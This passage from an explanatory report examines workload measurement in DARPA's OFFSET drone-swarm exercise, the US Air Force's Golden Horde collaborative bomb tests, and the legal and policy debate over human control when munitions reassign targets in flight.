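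Adams and colleagues also write in the abstract that the scores crossed the overload threshold "frequently". That is consistent with 3 per cent, because a commander's score can cross the threshold many times and drop back within seconds. Eight of the twelve shifts included at least one overload score, but the paper does not give the number of separate crossings, so it is hard to judge how often they happened.

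The overall figure also averages busy periods with quiet ones, including shifts with only about 30 vehicles. The busy periods matter more to a military user.

### What overloaded the commanders

The busiest period was on 16 November, when distinguished visitors came to watch. The team planned to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving for half an hour. SC2, who was in command, rated stress at 7 out of 7 about fifteen minutes before the start. Soon after launch, vehicles were blocking each other. A commander would normally wait for them to find a way out on their own, but with visitors watching, SC2 began giving extra orders early.

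The highest score in the study, 70, came seven minutes into that shift, when SC2 was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck and whether the ones coming back had finished their jobs or had "died" in the scenario. In the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16 per cent of scores were in overload, compared with less than 5 per cent for the rest of the shift.

The next day, the wind gusted at 28 miles an hour and the radio network kept failing. SC2 was overloaded for 4 minutes and 15 seconds, the longest overload of the study, while the team restarted the software with only 30 simulated vehicles and SC2 struggled to issue orders. Later in the shift, some of the older drones began falling from the sky, probably because of the wind. SC2's display had not been receiving the vehicles' positions, and colleagues were asking SC2 to bring the drones back.

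By contrast, SC1 was in overload for a total of one minute on 14 November, according to the scores, even though the shift was one of the longest and had at least 86 real vehicles. So the number of vehicles alone does not explain the overloads.

The interviews after the exercise point to a better explanation. SC1 reported feeling "red lined" when the dispatcher, the program that assigned vehicles to tactics, could not be trusted. In one live-virtual shift, the dispatcher assigned both real and simulated drones, so SC1 had to select the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew in the launch area. On another occasion, SC1 kept sending orders while the displayed positions were at least half a minute out of date, which SC1 described as "flying blind."

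Both commanders also found it tiring to choose individual vehicles for a tactic, and both mentioned the effort of talking to colleagues outside the headset. SC1 found the prepared mission plans fairly easy to run, though starting one caused a lot of anxiety because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. Adams similarly said in Oregon State University's podcast interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that workload rose while a commander prepared a play and fell once the order went out, but barely changed when the commander started a mission plan.

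Adams also said in the interview that the commanders answered "no" when asked if they had ever felt unable to continue. That fits SC2's report of only physical tiredness after standing through shifts of more than three hours, but SC1's answer in the paper was less reassuring.

An enemy would try to jam an armed swarm's radios and shoot down its drones, so failures like these might force the commander to take over work from the software just as decisions about targets became urgent.

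### Did one person supervise a hundred robots?

The main single-commander shifts, from 14 to 17 November, used between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones. On 16 November, SC2 sent out 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The total for the shift reached 103 only after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. These are counts of the different vehicles used, which were not all active at once.

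The team had planned to use 118 real vehicles on 17 November, but the radio failures prevented it. Of the measured shifts, only the last had more than 100 real vehicles in the launch area. It had 140, and both commanders worked it together, each taking half of CCAST's part of the town. They sent out 110 different vehicles, including simulated ones. SC1 thought sharing the job had lowered the workload, while SC2 thought it had raised it, partly because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing. The researchers had sensor data only for SC1.

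In the shifts that the researchers measured, one person supervised a hundred vehicles only when some of them were simulated. This matters because simulated vehicles could not block each other and carried out their orders automatically. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* states that the team deployed up to 250 vehicles at once, more than the paper lists for CCAST in any single shift.

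Adams and colleagues also report no score for how well the missions went. They write that the commanders completed them successfully, but on 17 November the team spent much of the shift trying to get the system to work. A count of the targets a commander found or missed while overloaded would be useful.

### How reliable are the scores?

The biggest gap is in visual workload. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the virtual-reality headset, so the researchers used an average value from a computer model of an earlier experiment. They did the same for speech in half of the shifts, because of missing equipment and recording problems. They calculated the overall score as

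score = 100 × (R + M) / 70.4,

where R is the result from the components they could measure, M is the average value for the missing ones, and 70.4 is the highest workload in the earlier model.

M stays the same whatever the commander is looking at. Watching more vehicles is likely to raise visual workload, but this part of the score could not rise to reflect that, or fall when there was less to watch. At one point in the last shift, SC1 had nothing to do but wait, and the cognitive and physical scores were both below 15, yet the overall score was still 35, well inside the normal range. This may be why the study found no underload.

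The sound meter also failed repeatedly because of a factory setting. It produced usable readings in only five shifts, and those readings made up 22 per cent of the data from those shifts. The researchers filled the gaps with random values centred on 61 decibels, about the level of a normal conversation. Since the algorithm calculates auditory workload entirely from changes in noise, most of the auditory component came from random numbers. Noise is also an input to the cognitive component.

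The researchers had also trained the neural networks on a different job, in which one person in a laboratory supervised a single simulated aircraft, with four tasks spread across several monitors.

Some of these problems could hide overload, but stress could make workload look higher than it was, because it raises heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm can mistake for physical effort. On 16 November the algorithm sometimes put SC2's physical workload above 60, although the researchers knew that SC2 was not moving nearly enough for that.

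The commanders' own workload ratings do not confirm the algorithm's estimates. The ratings averaged 33, compared with 47 for the algorithm, and the two sets of averages are almost unrelated across the twelve shifts, with a correlation of about −0.1. The clearest conflict is in the second hotel shift, when SC1 had only 26 simulated vehicles. The algorithm gave that shift its highest average score and its largest share of overload, but SC1 gave it the lowest rating of all twelve. The researchers had no usable noise or speech data for that day. The ratings may be wrong too, since people doing demanding work do not always judge their workload well, and a seven-point scale is coarse.

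Adams and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call the visual estimates "a clear limitation". They argue that leaving out the missing components would have guaranteed scores that were too low. They consider average values reasonable because the components are unlikely to all peak at once. They chose the laboratory task because it was the closest match among the tasks for which they had a tested model. They also argue that no laboratory could reproduce the wind, cold and broken radios of a field exercise.

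The researchers' best argument is that the scores generally rose and fell with what the commanders were doing. For example, SC2's score climbed while SC2 was preparing orders and fell after the visitors had left. This is good evidence that the algorithm picked up changes in workload, but weaker evidence that 60 was the right threshold for overload, and the 3 per cent figure depends on that threshold. During the visitors' 35 minutes, SC2's scores averaged 55 and mostly lay within five points of that. If the true values were five points higher, about half of that period would count as overload instead of 16 per cent.

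The effective sample size is also smaller than 12,181, because scores taken five seconds apart draw on overlapping readings and all the scores come from two experts.

The commanders also did not have to judge who was hostile, because printed tags stood for fighters and civilians. Adams and colleagues expect that workload could rise if the recognition software made more mistakes or if commanders had to check live video. A commander who approves each target for an armed swarm would probably have to check that video. The study supports the conclusion that a trained expert can command a large unarmed swarm through group orders if the software mostly works, but it does not show that one person could also check a hundred robots' targets.

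### What later studies add

Adams has since repeated the measurements with an eye tracker. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested six trained pilots from the drone delivery company Wing on a simulator. Each pilot supervised about 30 aircraft for an hour, and a larger group later the same day. The larger group peaked at 96 aircraft in the first week of tests and 65 in the second. The average workload score was about 29 for both group sizes and never came close to overload.

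A computer model had predicted something very different. It assumed that the workload from watching *n* aircraft would be

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln *n*),

where *a* is the workload from watching one. Going from 30 aircraft to 90 would then raise the workload from watching them by about 20 per cent. With other tasks included, the model predicted average scores of 78 for the smaller group and 92 for the larger one, both far into overload. The OFFSET study had filled its gaps with values from the same modelling tool, though from a different model. The mismatch is a reason to be cautious about those values, and it suggests that they could have been too high as well as too low.

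The Wing report goes too far in claiming to "debunk" the theory that pilots do worse with more aircraft. Every pilot supervised the larger group second, so practice may have hidden some of the extra work. Wing's aircraft also need little help, and the pilots' main decision was whether to pause all deliveries. Even so, a few pilots still had not paused them minutes after bad weather appeared on the display, probably because they had not noticed it. A normal workload score therefore does not guarantee that a supervisor will notice a critical event.

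A recent study supports SC1's complaint about choosing vehicles one at a time. In *To Swarm or Not to Swarm*, Bjurling, Granlund and colleagues (2026) compared ways of controlling 20 simulated drones in a search at sea. People reported much lower workload and found more objects when they gave tasks to the whole swarm than when they set each drone's route. A system that allowed both methods was easier than controlling each drone, but people did worse at finding objects with it than with swarm control alone, partly because they had to keep deciding which method to use. CCAST's commanders faced a similar choice whenever the dispatcher performed poorly.

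Unexpected problems also seem to stress people in much smaller experiments. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), 18 volunteers worked with robots through software that included a language model. Their heart rate and skin response rose when something they needed was unavailable and they had to send robots to look for an alternative.

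Swarms also change size as drones fail or return for batteries. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones and asked them which colour of drone had vanished. After the swarm had shrunk slightly, people tended to rate their workload higher than if it had been that size all along. Sudden large increases in swarm size made them less accurate. Watching short clips is very different from commanding a mission, and the researchers point out that software could do most of this monitoring.

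Workload data on trained military users is much harder to find. Wing's pilots are professionals but, as far as the report indicates, civilians. *FleetScape* (2026) also used experienced drone pilots, with fleets of no more than 15 drones. Sensor data from a trial with soldiers, like the one planned for Fort Benning, would be more useful than another test with CCAST's developers.

The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) describes a more recent three-week experiment near Copehill Down in England, in which British, American and Australian troops took turns flying drone swarms. The experiment mainly aimed to share data between the three countries' systems, and the account includes no workload measurements. The army plans to add simulated drones in 2027 to reach the size of swarm it might use in combat.

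## Golden Horde bombs that share targets in flight, 2019–2021

Between December 2020 and May 2021, US Air Force F-16s dropped twelve modified bombs over New Mexico in three test flights. The bombs exchanged data by radio as they glided down, and onboard software worked out which bomb should hit which target. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) ran the programme, called Golden Horde. It put swarm software on real munitions, whereas OFFSET's robots had carried pretend weapons. People have less room to correct a mistake with a swarm of bombs than with drones, because an operator can tell a drone to land, but a bomb will hit the ground somewhere within minutes of its release.

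### CODE and the loss of contact

DARPA had already worked on a related problem with drones in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), which was for places where an enemy jams radios and satellite navigation. Until then, each drone had needed at least one operator, and a drone that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). With CODE, one mission commander gave a whole team of drones its objectives and supervised it while the radio worked. If the link failed, the drones kept pursuing those objectives. They shared what they detected and reassigned tasks as the situation changed.

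DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, with up to six real drones and 24 simulated ones. In some runs the drones had no communications or GPS for long periods. They searched for targets, some of which appeared only during the run, and carried out mock attacks on them. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real drones and up to 14 simulated ones faced virtual targets and threats. The tests were therefore good evidence that a team could keep coordinating under jamming, but not that it could recognise a real target on the ground. DARPA then arranged to hand the software to Naval Air Systems Command.

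A CODE team that had lost contact relied entirely on its commander's earlier instructions. Golden Horde's bombs relied on earlier instructions in much the same way from the moment they left the aircraft, at least until the third flight.

### How the bombs worked

In June 2019 the Air Force gave up on Gray Wolf, a planned low-cost cruise missile that would attack in swarms, and moved the money to Golden Horde, which aimed to make weapons the service already owned cooperate. Brigadier General Anthony Genatempo, who ran the Air Force's weapons programmes, contrasted this with the 2018 strikes on Syria, in which planners had given each missile its own launch time, route and target. *AFRL's New Goal*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported his example of two weapons destroying a target four minutes before the next two arrive. The second pair uses those four minutes to divert to another target.

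AFRL chose the Small Diameter Bomb for its tests, a 250-pound Boeing glide bomb that steers to a set of coordinates. The contractor Scientific Applications & Research Associates (SARA) won a $100 million contract to lead the work. Its team added:

- a seeker that detects GPS jammers and can guide the bomb to one
- a radio for exchanging data with the other bombs
- a processor that held the plays and the rules of engagement.

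In OFFSET, a person usually picked the plays during the mission. For Golden Horde, people approved a playbook before take-off, and the software then switched plays on or off by itself when preset conditions were met (AFRL, *Golden Horde Colosseum*, 2021).

The rules of engagement set out what the bombs could and could not do, and what should happen if they found no acceptable option. AFRL has not published a playbook. A simple play might tell the bombs to hit the two most important targets at the same moment if at least two bombs are in radio contact. Writing useful plays was evidently difficult. In September 2020, three months before the first drop, the Air Force was still working out how to do it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

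After release, the bombs had to link up by radio, compare anything their seekers detected with the stored priorities, choose a play and then divide the targets among themselves. Each bomb's processor then had to send the new target's coordinates to the navigation system, which steered the bomb.

The seeker was the only added part that could sense anything on the ground, and AFRL describes it as detecting jammers, not vehicles or buildings. So when AFRL reports that the bombs "identified" other targets, it most likely means that the software picked them from locations people had loaded.

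### December 2020: two bombs

On 15 December 2020 an F-16 dropped two of the bombs over White Sands Missile Range. (*Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021) dates the drop to 13 December, but AFRL's announcement and most press reports give the 15th.) The bombs established communication with each other, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. A mission planner had loaded rules under which the jammer was not the top priority, so the software chose two higher-priority targets.

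The bombs did not hit the targets. Because of what AFRL called an "improper weapon software load", the processors' commands never reached the navigation systems, and both bombs came down on a fail-safe location instead.

Scott, in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*, called the flight a partial success, which is fair, and wrote that the bombs could not pass targeting updates to each other. But AFRL places the fault inside each bomb, between the processor and the steering, which would mean the radio link and the joint decision both worked.

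The fail-safe location also worked. When the bombs could not steer to the new targets the software had chosen, they came down in a place set aside for such a failure. The rules of engagement alone could not have provided that protection, because they governed the software's choice of targets and the fault occurred after that choice.

The War Zone's *The Age Of Swarming Air-Launched Munitions Has Officially Begun* describes the jammer as one of several possible targets set out on the range and calls the two high-priority targets "simulated". Those two could have been mock-ups or just coordinates on bare ground, since this type of bomb can be aimed at coordinates alone. The jammer was almost certainly real, because the seekers picked up its signal. The evidence that the other targets in the three flights were real is weaker.

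### February 2021: four bombs

AFRL's team fixed the software and checked it in simulations that included bomb hardware. On 19 February 2021 an F-16 dropped four bombs near Holloman Air Force Base. According to AFRL, the bombs detected a target that appeared during the mission, then assigned themselves to "multiple targets" and hit them in a synchronised attack.

Arriving together makes it harder for defenders to deal with the bombs one at a time. It also means that the bombs have to agree on a time, and the slowest bomb sets the limit. If the four bombs need at least t₁, t₂, t₃ and t₄ seconds to reach their targets, the earliest moment at which they can all arrive is

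T = max(t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄).

If the four times are 150, 156, 163 and 170 seconds, the first bomb has to lose 20 seconds, for example by flying a longer route. A glide bomb has no engine to regain height, so it cannot lose much time this way and still reach its target. Each change of target can alter the four times, and the bombs may have to agree on a new T.

The published evidence for this flight is thin. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Air Force did not say what the targets were. The War Zone's *Golden Horde Swarming Munitions Program Back On Target* describes official photographs that show four puffs of smoke and dirt close together. The photographs are evidence that four bombs landed near each other, but not that each hit the target its software had assigned.

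The pop-up target may have been a jammer, switched on after the release, that the seekers could have detected. Testers could also have fed the bombs data about a target that did not exist. In either case, the people running the test knew the target would appear, and the rules they had loaded determined how the software would treat it.

### May 2021: six bombs and a ground station

On 25 May 2021 two F-16s released six bombs at the same time over White Sands, four from one aircraft and two from the other. A ground station joined the bombs' radio network and sent them an in-flight target update, a command to attack a new high-priority target.

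AFRL (2021) explains that such a message comes from outside the swarm and directs it to act. This one seems to have gone to the group and not to a particular bomb. If so, the ground station chose the target and the bombs' software chose which bomb would hit it.

AFRL did not say who picked the new target or whether a person approved the message. A member of the test team presumably did both. But AFRL wanted the bombs to work with Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and weapons across the services. Software elsewhere in such a network could also generate target updates.

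Two bombs hit a single target together, and two others hit separate targets at the same moment. AFRL did not describe what the remaining two did, though one or both may have gone to the new target. Eglin Air Force Base's *Golden Horde completes final test flight* reported that the bombs struck "each planned target", so the test team probably knew about the new target before the bombs received the update. This is normal on a range, where staff have to know where bombs may land.

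In 2019, Genatempo proposed a weapon that would divert if an earlier one had already destroyed its target. None of AFRL's flight announcements describes this happening. The bombs that arrived together could not have done it, because there was no earlier strike to respond to. A later bomb would also need a way to detect that the first attack had worked. Its seeker might detect that a jammer had stopped transmitting, but not that a building had collapsed.

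| | December 2020 | February 2021 | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed before take-off | Priorities, rules of engagement, plays and a fail-safe location | Rules of engagement and plays | Mission objectives, rules of engagement and plays |
| Aircrew | Released two bombs | Released four bombs | Two crews released six bombs at the same time |
| Weapons | Detected a jammer and ranked two other targets above it, but did not steer to them | Detected a pop-up target, divided several targets and timed their hits | Chose plays, accepted the new target and timed their hits |
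| Ground station | No reported role | No reported role | Sent a new high-priority target |
| Targets physically present | A jammer, and possibly mock-ups of others | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The aircrews may have done more than the table shows, but no public account gives them any part in choosing targets during the flights.

### Why AFRL called the bombs semi-autonomous

AFRL gave two different reasons for calling the weapons semi-autonomous. In its announcement of the first flight, the reason was that they obeyed predefined rules and used only approved plays. This does little to distinguish them from fully autonomous weapons, which would also follow rules that people had written.

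Its fact sheet gives a better reason. The bombs would engage only targets, or specific target groups, that a human operator had selected during mission planning. This closely follows the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. Sprague (2021) repeated the reason in *AFRL, Defense Innovation Unit launch new phase of Golden Horde Vanguard program* after the flights had ended.

The first flight fits this description if planners had loaded the jammer and the two other targets beforehand, as they probably had. The software then only had to rank targets that people had already selected. The pop-up target in the second flight is more doubtful. If planners had listed a specific jammer and switched it on later, a person had selected it. If the rules allowed the bombs to attack any jammer they detected, people had selected only a type of target, which is too broad for the Pentagon's definition.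 AFRL has not published the rules, so outsiders cannot tell which case applies.

The third flight does not fit the fact sheet's wording, because the new target arrived after mission planning had ended. It could still meet the Pentagon's definition if a person at the ground station selected the target.

Air & Space Forces Magazine explained that the bombs would not look for targets outside the criteria in their plays. The War Zone suggested that later weapons might be launched into a general area before anyone had identified a specific target. Both accounts can be true, because people can write the criteria as broadly as they like.

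### The cancelled decoy and the move to simulation

AFRL had also planned to fit the technology to the Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, which confuses or jams enemy air defences. Georgia Tech Applied Research Corporation received an $85 million contract for that version in 2019, Defense Daily reported. AFRL planned to fly the decoys alone and then, in autumn 2021, with the bombs.

The joint flight might have been the most useful of the series. All twelve bombs were the same type, so the software could treat them as largely interchangeable. In a mixed group, the software would have had to give different weapons different jobs, such as sending decoys to distract a radar while the bombs approached.

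By September 2020 Brigadier General Heath Collins had taken charge of weapons programmes and was openly unsure whether the decoy had a long-term place in Golden Horde. The bomb tests went ahead partly because the team had already made many of the modifications. AFRL cancelled both decoy flights after the second bomb test. Its commander, Heather Pringle, said the laboratory wanted an environment in which more companies could compete with their own designs, according to Breaking Defense's *AFRL's Golden Horde To Test Swarming Munitions In Digital 'Colosseum'*.

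Money may have contributed too, although AFRL did not give it as a reason. The Air Force had requested about $72 million for the programme in 2021. Defense Daily's *Defense Authorizers Propose Reductions in Air Force Request for Golden Horde* reported that members of Congress had proposed significant cuts.

The new environment, called the Colosseum, combined simulated weapons, real bomb hardware connected to simulations, and small drones that stood in for bombs. In September 2021 AFRL and its partners opened a competition there with eight entrants, six of them companies. Sprague wrote that the entrants would compete every quarter and that the winners would fly their software on drones in 2022.

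Simulation was a sensible next step. Three flights, one of which missed its intended targets, are too few to show how often the software would fail, and a simulator can run thousands of attacks at little cost. Simulation is less suited to catching mistakes like the one in December 2020, which people made while preparing the actual bombs.

### The decision on fielding

General Arnold Bunch, head of Air Force Materiel Command, told reporters on 4 June 2021, ten days after the last drop, that Golden Horde would not immediately become a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a formally established purchasing programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Despite Golden Horde Success, USAF Not Ready to Make Technology Program* reported that Bunch considered the demonstrations a success but wanted more virtual experiments before any further flights. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* quoted him as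 wanting to "determine what the gain out of that system may be".

The question was reasonable, because the flights had not answered it. They showed bombs coordinating, but AFRL did not publish a comparison with ordinary Small Diameter Bombs that each had a target set in advance. Against fixed, known targets, the ordinary bombs might do just as well for less money. Sharing targets should help when targets move or appear late, or when defenders shoot down some of the bombs and the others have to make up for the losses. AFRL reported no such losses in the three flights.

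AFRL had said after the first flight that it had no plans to field this version of the bomb, which was only a testbed, so the decision did not take a weapon away from combat units. Collins preferred to have manufacturers build the technology into future weapons rather than fit new radios to the thousands already in storage.

### Successors to 2026

In late 2022 Kristen Baldwin, a senior Air Force technology official, said Golden Horde would close down and move into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That programme is developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. Baldwin said other efforts would also use data from Golden Horde. It is unclear how much of the bombs' software the new aircraft use.

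The seeker has a clearer successor in the jammer-homing seekers that the Pentagon ordered from SARA in May 2024, under a contract worth about $23.6 million. They were for winged bombs going to Ukraine, where Russian jamming had made GPS-guided weapons much less effective. The War Zone's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers* connects the purchase to SARA's work on Golden Horde. But a bomb can home in on a jammer by itself, and nothing in the contract announcement suggests that these bombs cooperate.

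The Air Force has revived the idea of cooperating weapons in its plan for cheap cruise missiles, the Family of Affordable Mass Missiles. Its budget documents for 2026 list "networked datalinks" and "collaborative autonomy behaviors" among the technologies to demonstrate, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Going Fast to Develop 'New Class' of Low-Cost Munitions* reported in March 2026. The service had $656.3 million to buy 3,010 of the missiles, or about $218,000 each. The technology would be built into these missiles at the factory, as Collins had wanted.

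In July 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Anduril, CoAspire and Zone 5 that could lead to seven-year contracts, and the Air Force hopes to buy nearly 28,000 missiles in five years. Anduril said that its Barracuda-500 had already made "Networked Collaborative Autonomy flights", according to *USAF Plans To Buy 28,000 Low-Cost Cruise Missiles In Five Years* (Trevithick, 2026). AFRL had used almost the same phrase for Golden Horde. Anduril did not say how many missiles flew together or whether they divided targets among themselves, and the Pentagon has not said how many of the 28,000 will be able to do so.

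## Whether the launching crew still decides the target when weapons reassign themselves

When a bomb can change targets after release, the crew's control over what it hits depends on which targets it can switch to. If it can switch only among targets that people picked before take-off, software decides little more than which bomb hits which target. If it can switch to anything that fits a description, people choose the kind of target and software chooses the specific one. The public record does not establish which of these applied to the Golden Horde bombs.

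### Three arrangements

| Arrangement | What people choose before launch | What software chooses in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | One target for each weapon | How to get there |
| Shared list | A list of targets for the whole group | Which weapon goes to which target |
| Approved description | A kind of target and an area | Which objects fit the description, and which weapon goes to each |

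Planners used fixed targets for the 2018 missile strikes on Syria. The first Golden Horde flight most likely used a shared list of targets. An order to hit any GPS jammer on the test range would be an example of an approved target description.

Suppose a crew releases four bombs with a shared list of two targets, a radar and a fuel depot. Each bomb can go to either one, so the number of ways to divide them is

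2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2⁴ = 16.

In all sixteen assignments, the bombs hit only objects that the crew chose, but the crew might still object to some of the assignments. In five, three or four bombs go to the radar. If houses are next to it, the crew may have been willing to use one bomb there but not four. A shared list therefore needs a limit on how many weapons can go to each target.

Suppose the crew has also approved strikes on anything in the area that fits a description, and a matching missile launcher drives in after the release. Each of the four bombs now has three possible targets, which makes 3⁴ = 81 assignments. Only 16 send no bomb at the launcher. The other 65 send at least one bomb at an object the crew never saw, and 29 of those leave the radar or the depot with no bomb.

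These numbers are not probabilities, because the software would rank the options. All four bombs might attack the launcher, or none might, depending on the priority people had given to launchers. People can also tighten the rules. Allowing at most one bomb on anything not on the list cuts the 65 to 32, and confining the bombs to the list cuts it to zero.

### The case that people still decide

The crew that releases a weapon has often had little say in its target. An analyst may find the target, a planner choose the weapon, a lawyer check the plan and a commander approve it before the pilot hears about it. On this view, whether a responsible person picked the target matters more than whether the crew did.

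US policy is close to this view. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment over the use of force" means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. Golden Horde programme officials said in Military Times' *Air Force gearing up for first flight test of Golden Horde* (2020) that operators still had to give the weapons their priorities and specify where they could and could not attack.

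These decisions limit what the software can do. Janes reported that the system could not violate its rules of engagement, but that safeguard depends on the quality of the rules and the sensors. If a seeker misidentified a weather radar as an air-defence radar, the bomb could follow its rules and still hit the wrong target.

Letting weapons reassign themselves could also allow the Air Force to fire fewer of them. In *Air Force Research Lab’s Golden Horde Swarming Weapons* (Hitchens, 2021), Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, said he expected cooperating weapons to make up for losses on the way to their targets.

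The arithmetic supports Gunzinger. Suppose each of the four bombs has a 70 per cent chance of getting past the defences, and one bomb is enough to destroy a target. With two bombs fixed on each target, the chance of destroying both is

(1 − 0.3²)² ≈ 0.83.

If the survivors can divide the targets after the losses, any two of them will do, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.3⁴ − 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.92.

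Five such bombs would do better than six with fixed targets. This assumes that the survivors learn about the losses in time and can still reach either target, which the Golden Horde flights did not test. A shared target list is enough to get the whole benefit, so Gunzinger's argument is not a reason to let the bombs attack anything the crew did not choose.

The argument for approved descriptions has to rest on targets that move or appear late. A bomb with fixed coordinates will hit whatever is there when it arrives, even if the launcher has left and a school bus has parked in its place. A bomb that can recognise a launcher might avoid that mistake. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government similarly argued that automated targeting can be more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. That is possible, but Golden Horde provides no evidence for it,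 since no public account of the flights mentions stand-ins for civilian vehicles or buildings.

### The case that they do not

The law of war requires attackers to tell military targets from civilian ones and to refrain from any attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A description can help with the first requirement, at least for objects such as military jammers, which civilians rarely own. It helps much less with the second, because the expected harm depends on what is near the target, and a missile launcher beside a clinic fits the same description as one in an empty field.

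Before the flight, planners can mark the clinic as off limits, but not a bus that happens to pass. A drone operator watching live video might see the bus and wait. The objection is weaker when the alternative is an ordinary glide bomb, because a pilot who releases one from tens of kilometres away may not see the bus either. But somebody has at least been able to study the place that the glide bomb will hit.

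The crew's information also gets older before the weapons arrive. In Just Security's example of a swarm sent after a tank formation, scouts saw the tanks twenty minutes before launch, and the drones still had to fly there. At 40 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel about 13 kilometres in twenty minutes, so by launch it could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 560 square kilometres. After two minutes, the circle would cover less than six square kilometres. A swarm that searches the larger circle is likely to find many more unrelated objects that resemble the tanks.

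An enemy could exploit this. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians (Gallego, 2026). The aim would be to make allies withdraw American access to their bases. In the worked example, an enemy who knew that the bombs gave priority to launchers could supply the third object by parking a convincing decoy next to a barracks full of allied soldiers. A shared list would be harder to exploit this way, though false data could still corrupt it.

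With larger groups, people also cannot review every outcome in advance. Twelve weapons and ten possible targets allow a trillion assignments, so people have to approve the method that picks among them and test a sample. The Department of Defense requires tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". This requirement is sensible, but the analysis cannot cover every case.

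Responsibility for a bad outcome is also unclear. Just Security doubts whether a commander who approved an attack on the tank formation could be held to account if the swarm later hit lone tanks unlawfully. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published in June 2026, a Defense Department official said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That does not settle what they should have foreseen. A commander who approves a description for a wide area, instead of two listed targets, can foresee what kind of thing the weapons will hit but not which ones.

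The directive partly solves this problem, because it requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care". Approving strikes on any armoured vehicle along a road full of refugees could therefore be a failure of care, even if the commander never chose a particular vehicle. To apply this standard, investigators would need to know exactly what the commander had approved.

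### How far a "target group" can stretch

Under the Pentagon's definitions, weapons that share a list of targets are semi-autonomous, while weapons given an approved target description are autonomous, because nobody has selected more than a type of target. Weapons that fall between these two cases are harder to classify.

One problem is when a group stops being a group, as with the tanks that scatter. Another is how much the operator must know about its members. The glossary defines a target group as "a discrete group of potential targets", and the word "potential" suggests that nobody has to confirm each vehicle in a formation. If the formation included an ambulance, hitting it would be an "unintended engagement" under the directive, but the weapon would still be semi-autonomous.

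An operator might order a weapon to hit any tank within 500 metres of a crossroads during the next three minutes. If a drone has just shown four enemy tanks there and nothing else, the operator has arguably selected those four. If nobody has looked, the operator has selected a type of target inside a small area. The wording of the order and the weapon's behaviour would be the same in both cases.

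The directive's treatment of homing missiles supports the more permissive reading, since it relies on crews to keep other objects out of the seeker's view. But keeping them out is harder with networked munitions. If a missile can search a circle one kilometre across and a group of bombs can search one ten kilometres across, the group covers a hundred times the area, which could contain far more objects that nobody selected.

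The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive, in force during the Golden Horde flights, was stricter about one related case. It required designers to ensure that if an uncrewed aircraft lost contact, its semi-autonomous weapons could attack only targets an operator had already selected. The rule covered uncrewed platforms, so it did not strictly apply to bombs from an F-16. The 2023 version omits this rule, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon should lead to much the same result.

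Weapons classified as semi-autonomous avoid the senior review. A networked munition's classification might depend only on a file that a mission planner loads before take-off. The bomb is semi-autonomous if the file lists coordinates, but autonomous if it specifies "any air-defence radar in this area". The directive partly addresses this. It requires the review for any weapon whose developers intend it to have both modes, and it bars commanders from using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one without approval. Outsiders can't easily check compliance without seeing the files.

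### Where the parties disagree

The official who spoke to NOTUS also said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Three months earlier, in a paper on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had concluded instead that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. This is the better reading because the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose targets without further input, which would make no sense if an operator always had to be in the loop.

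The official may have counted deciding to launch as being "in the loop". By that definition, the Golden Horde crews were in the loop too, even though AFRL described the bombs' technology as working "without real-time human intervention". But the phrase would then apply equally to all three arrangements, and readers couldn't tell from it who chose the target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines autonomous weapons differently. Its 2021 position describes them as weapons whose user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. That definition covers weapons given an approved description of a target, but not weapons that share a list of targets. The committee wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. It would allow others away from civilians, with limits on the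 kind of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Bombs hunting for military jammers might well meet those conditions in an empty desert, but probably would not over a city.

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic (2023) called for a treaty and for US laws that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They also wanted the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. Congress has since acted on part of this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver and report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports go to congressional committees and may not be made public.

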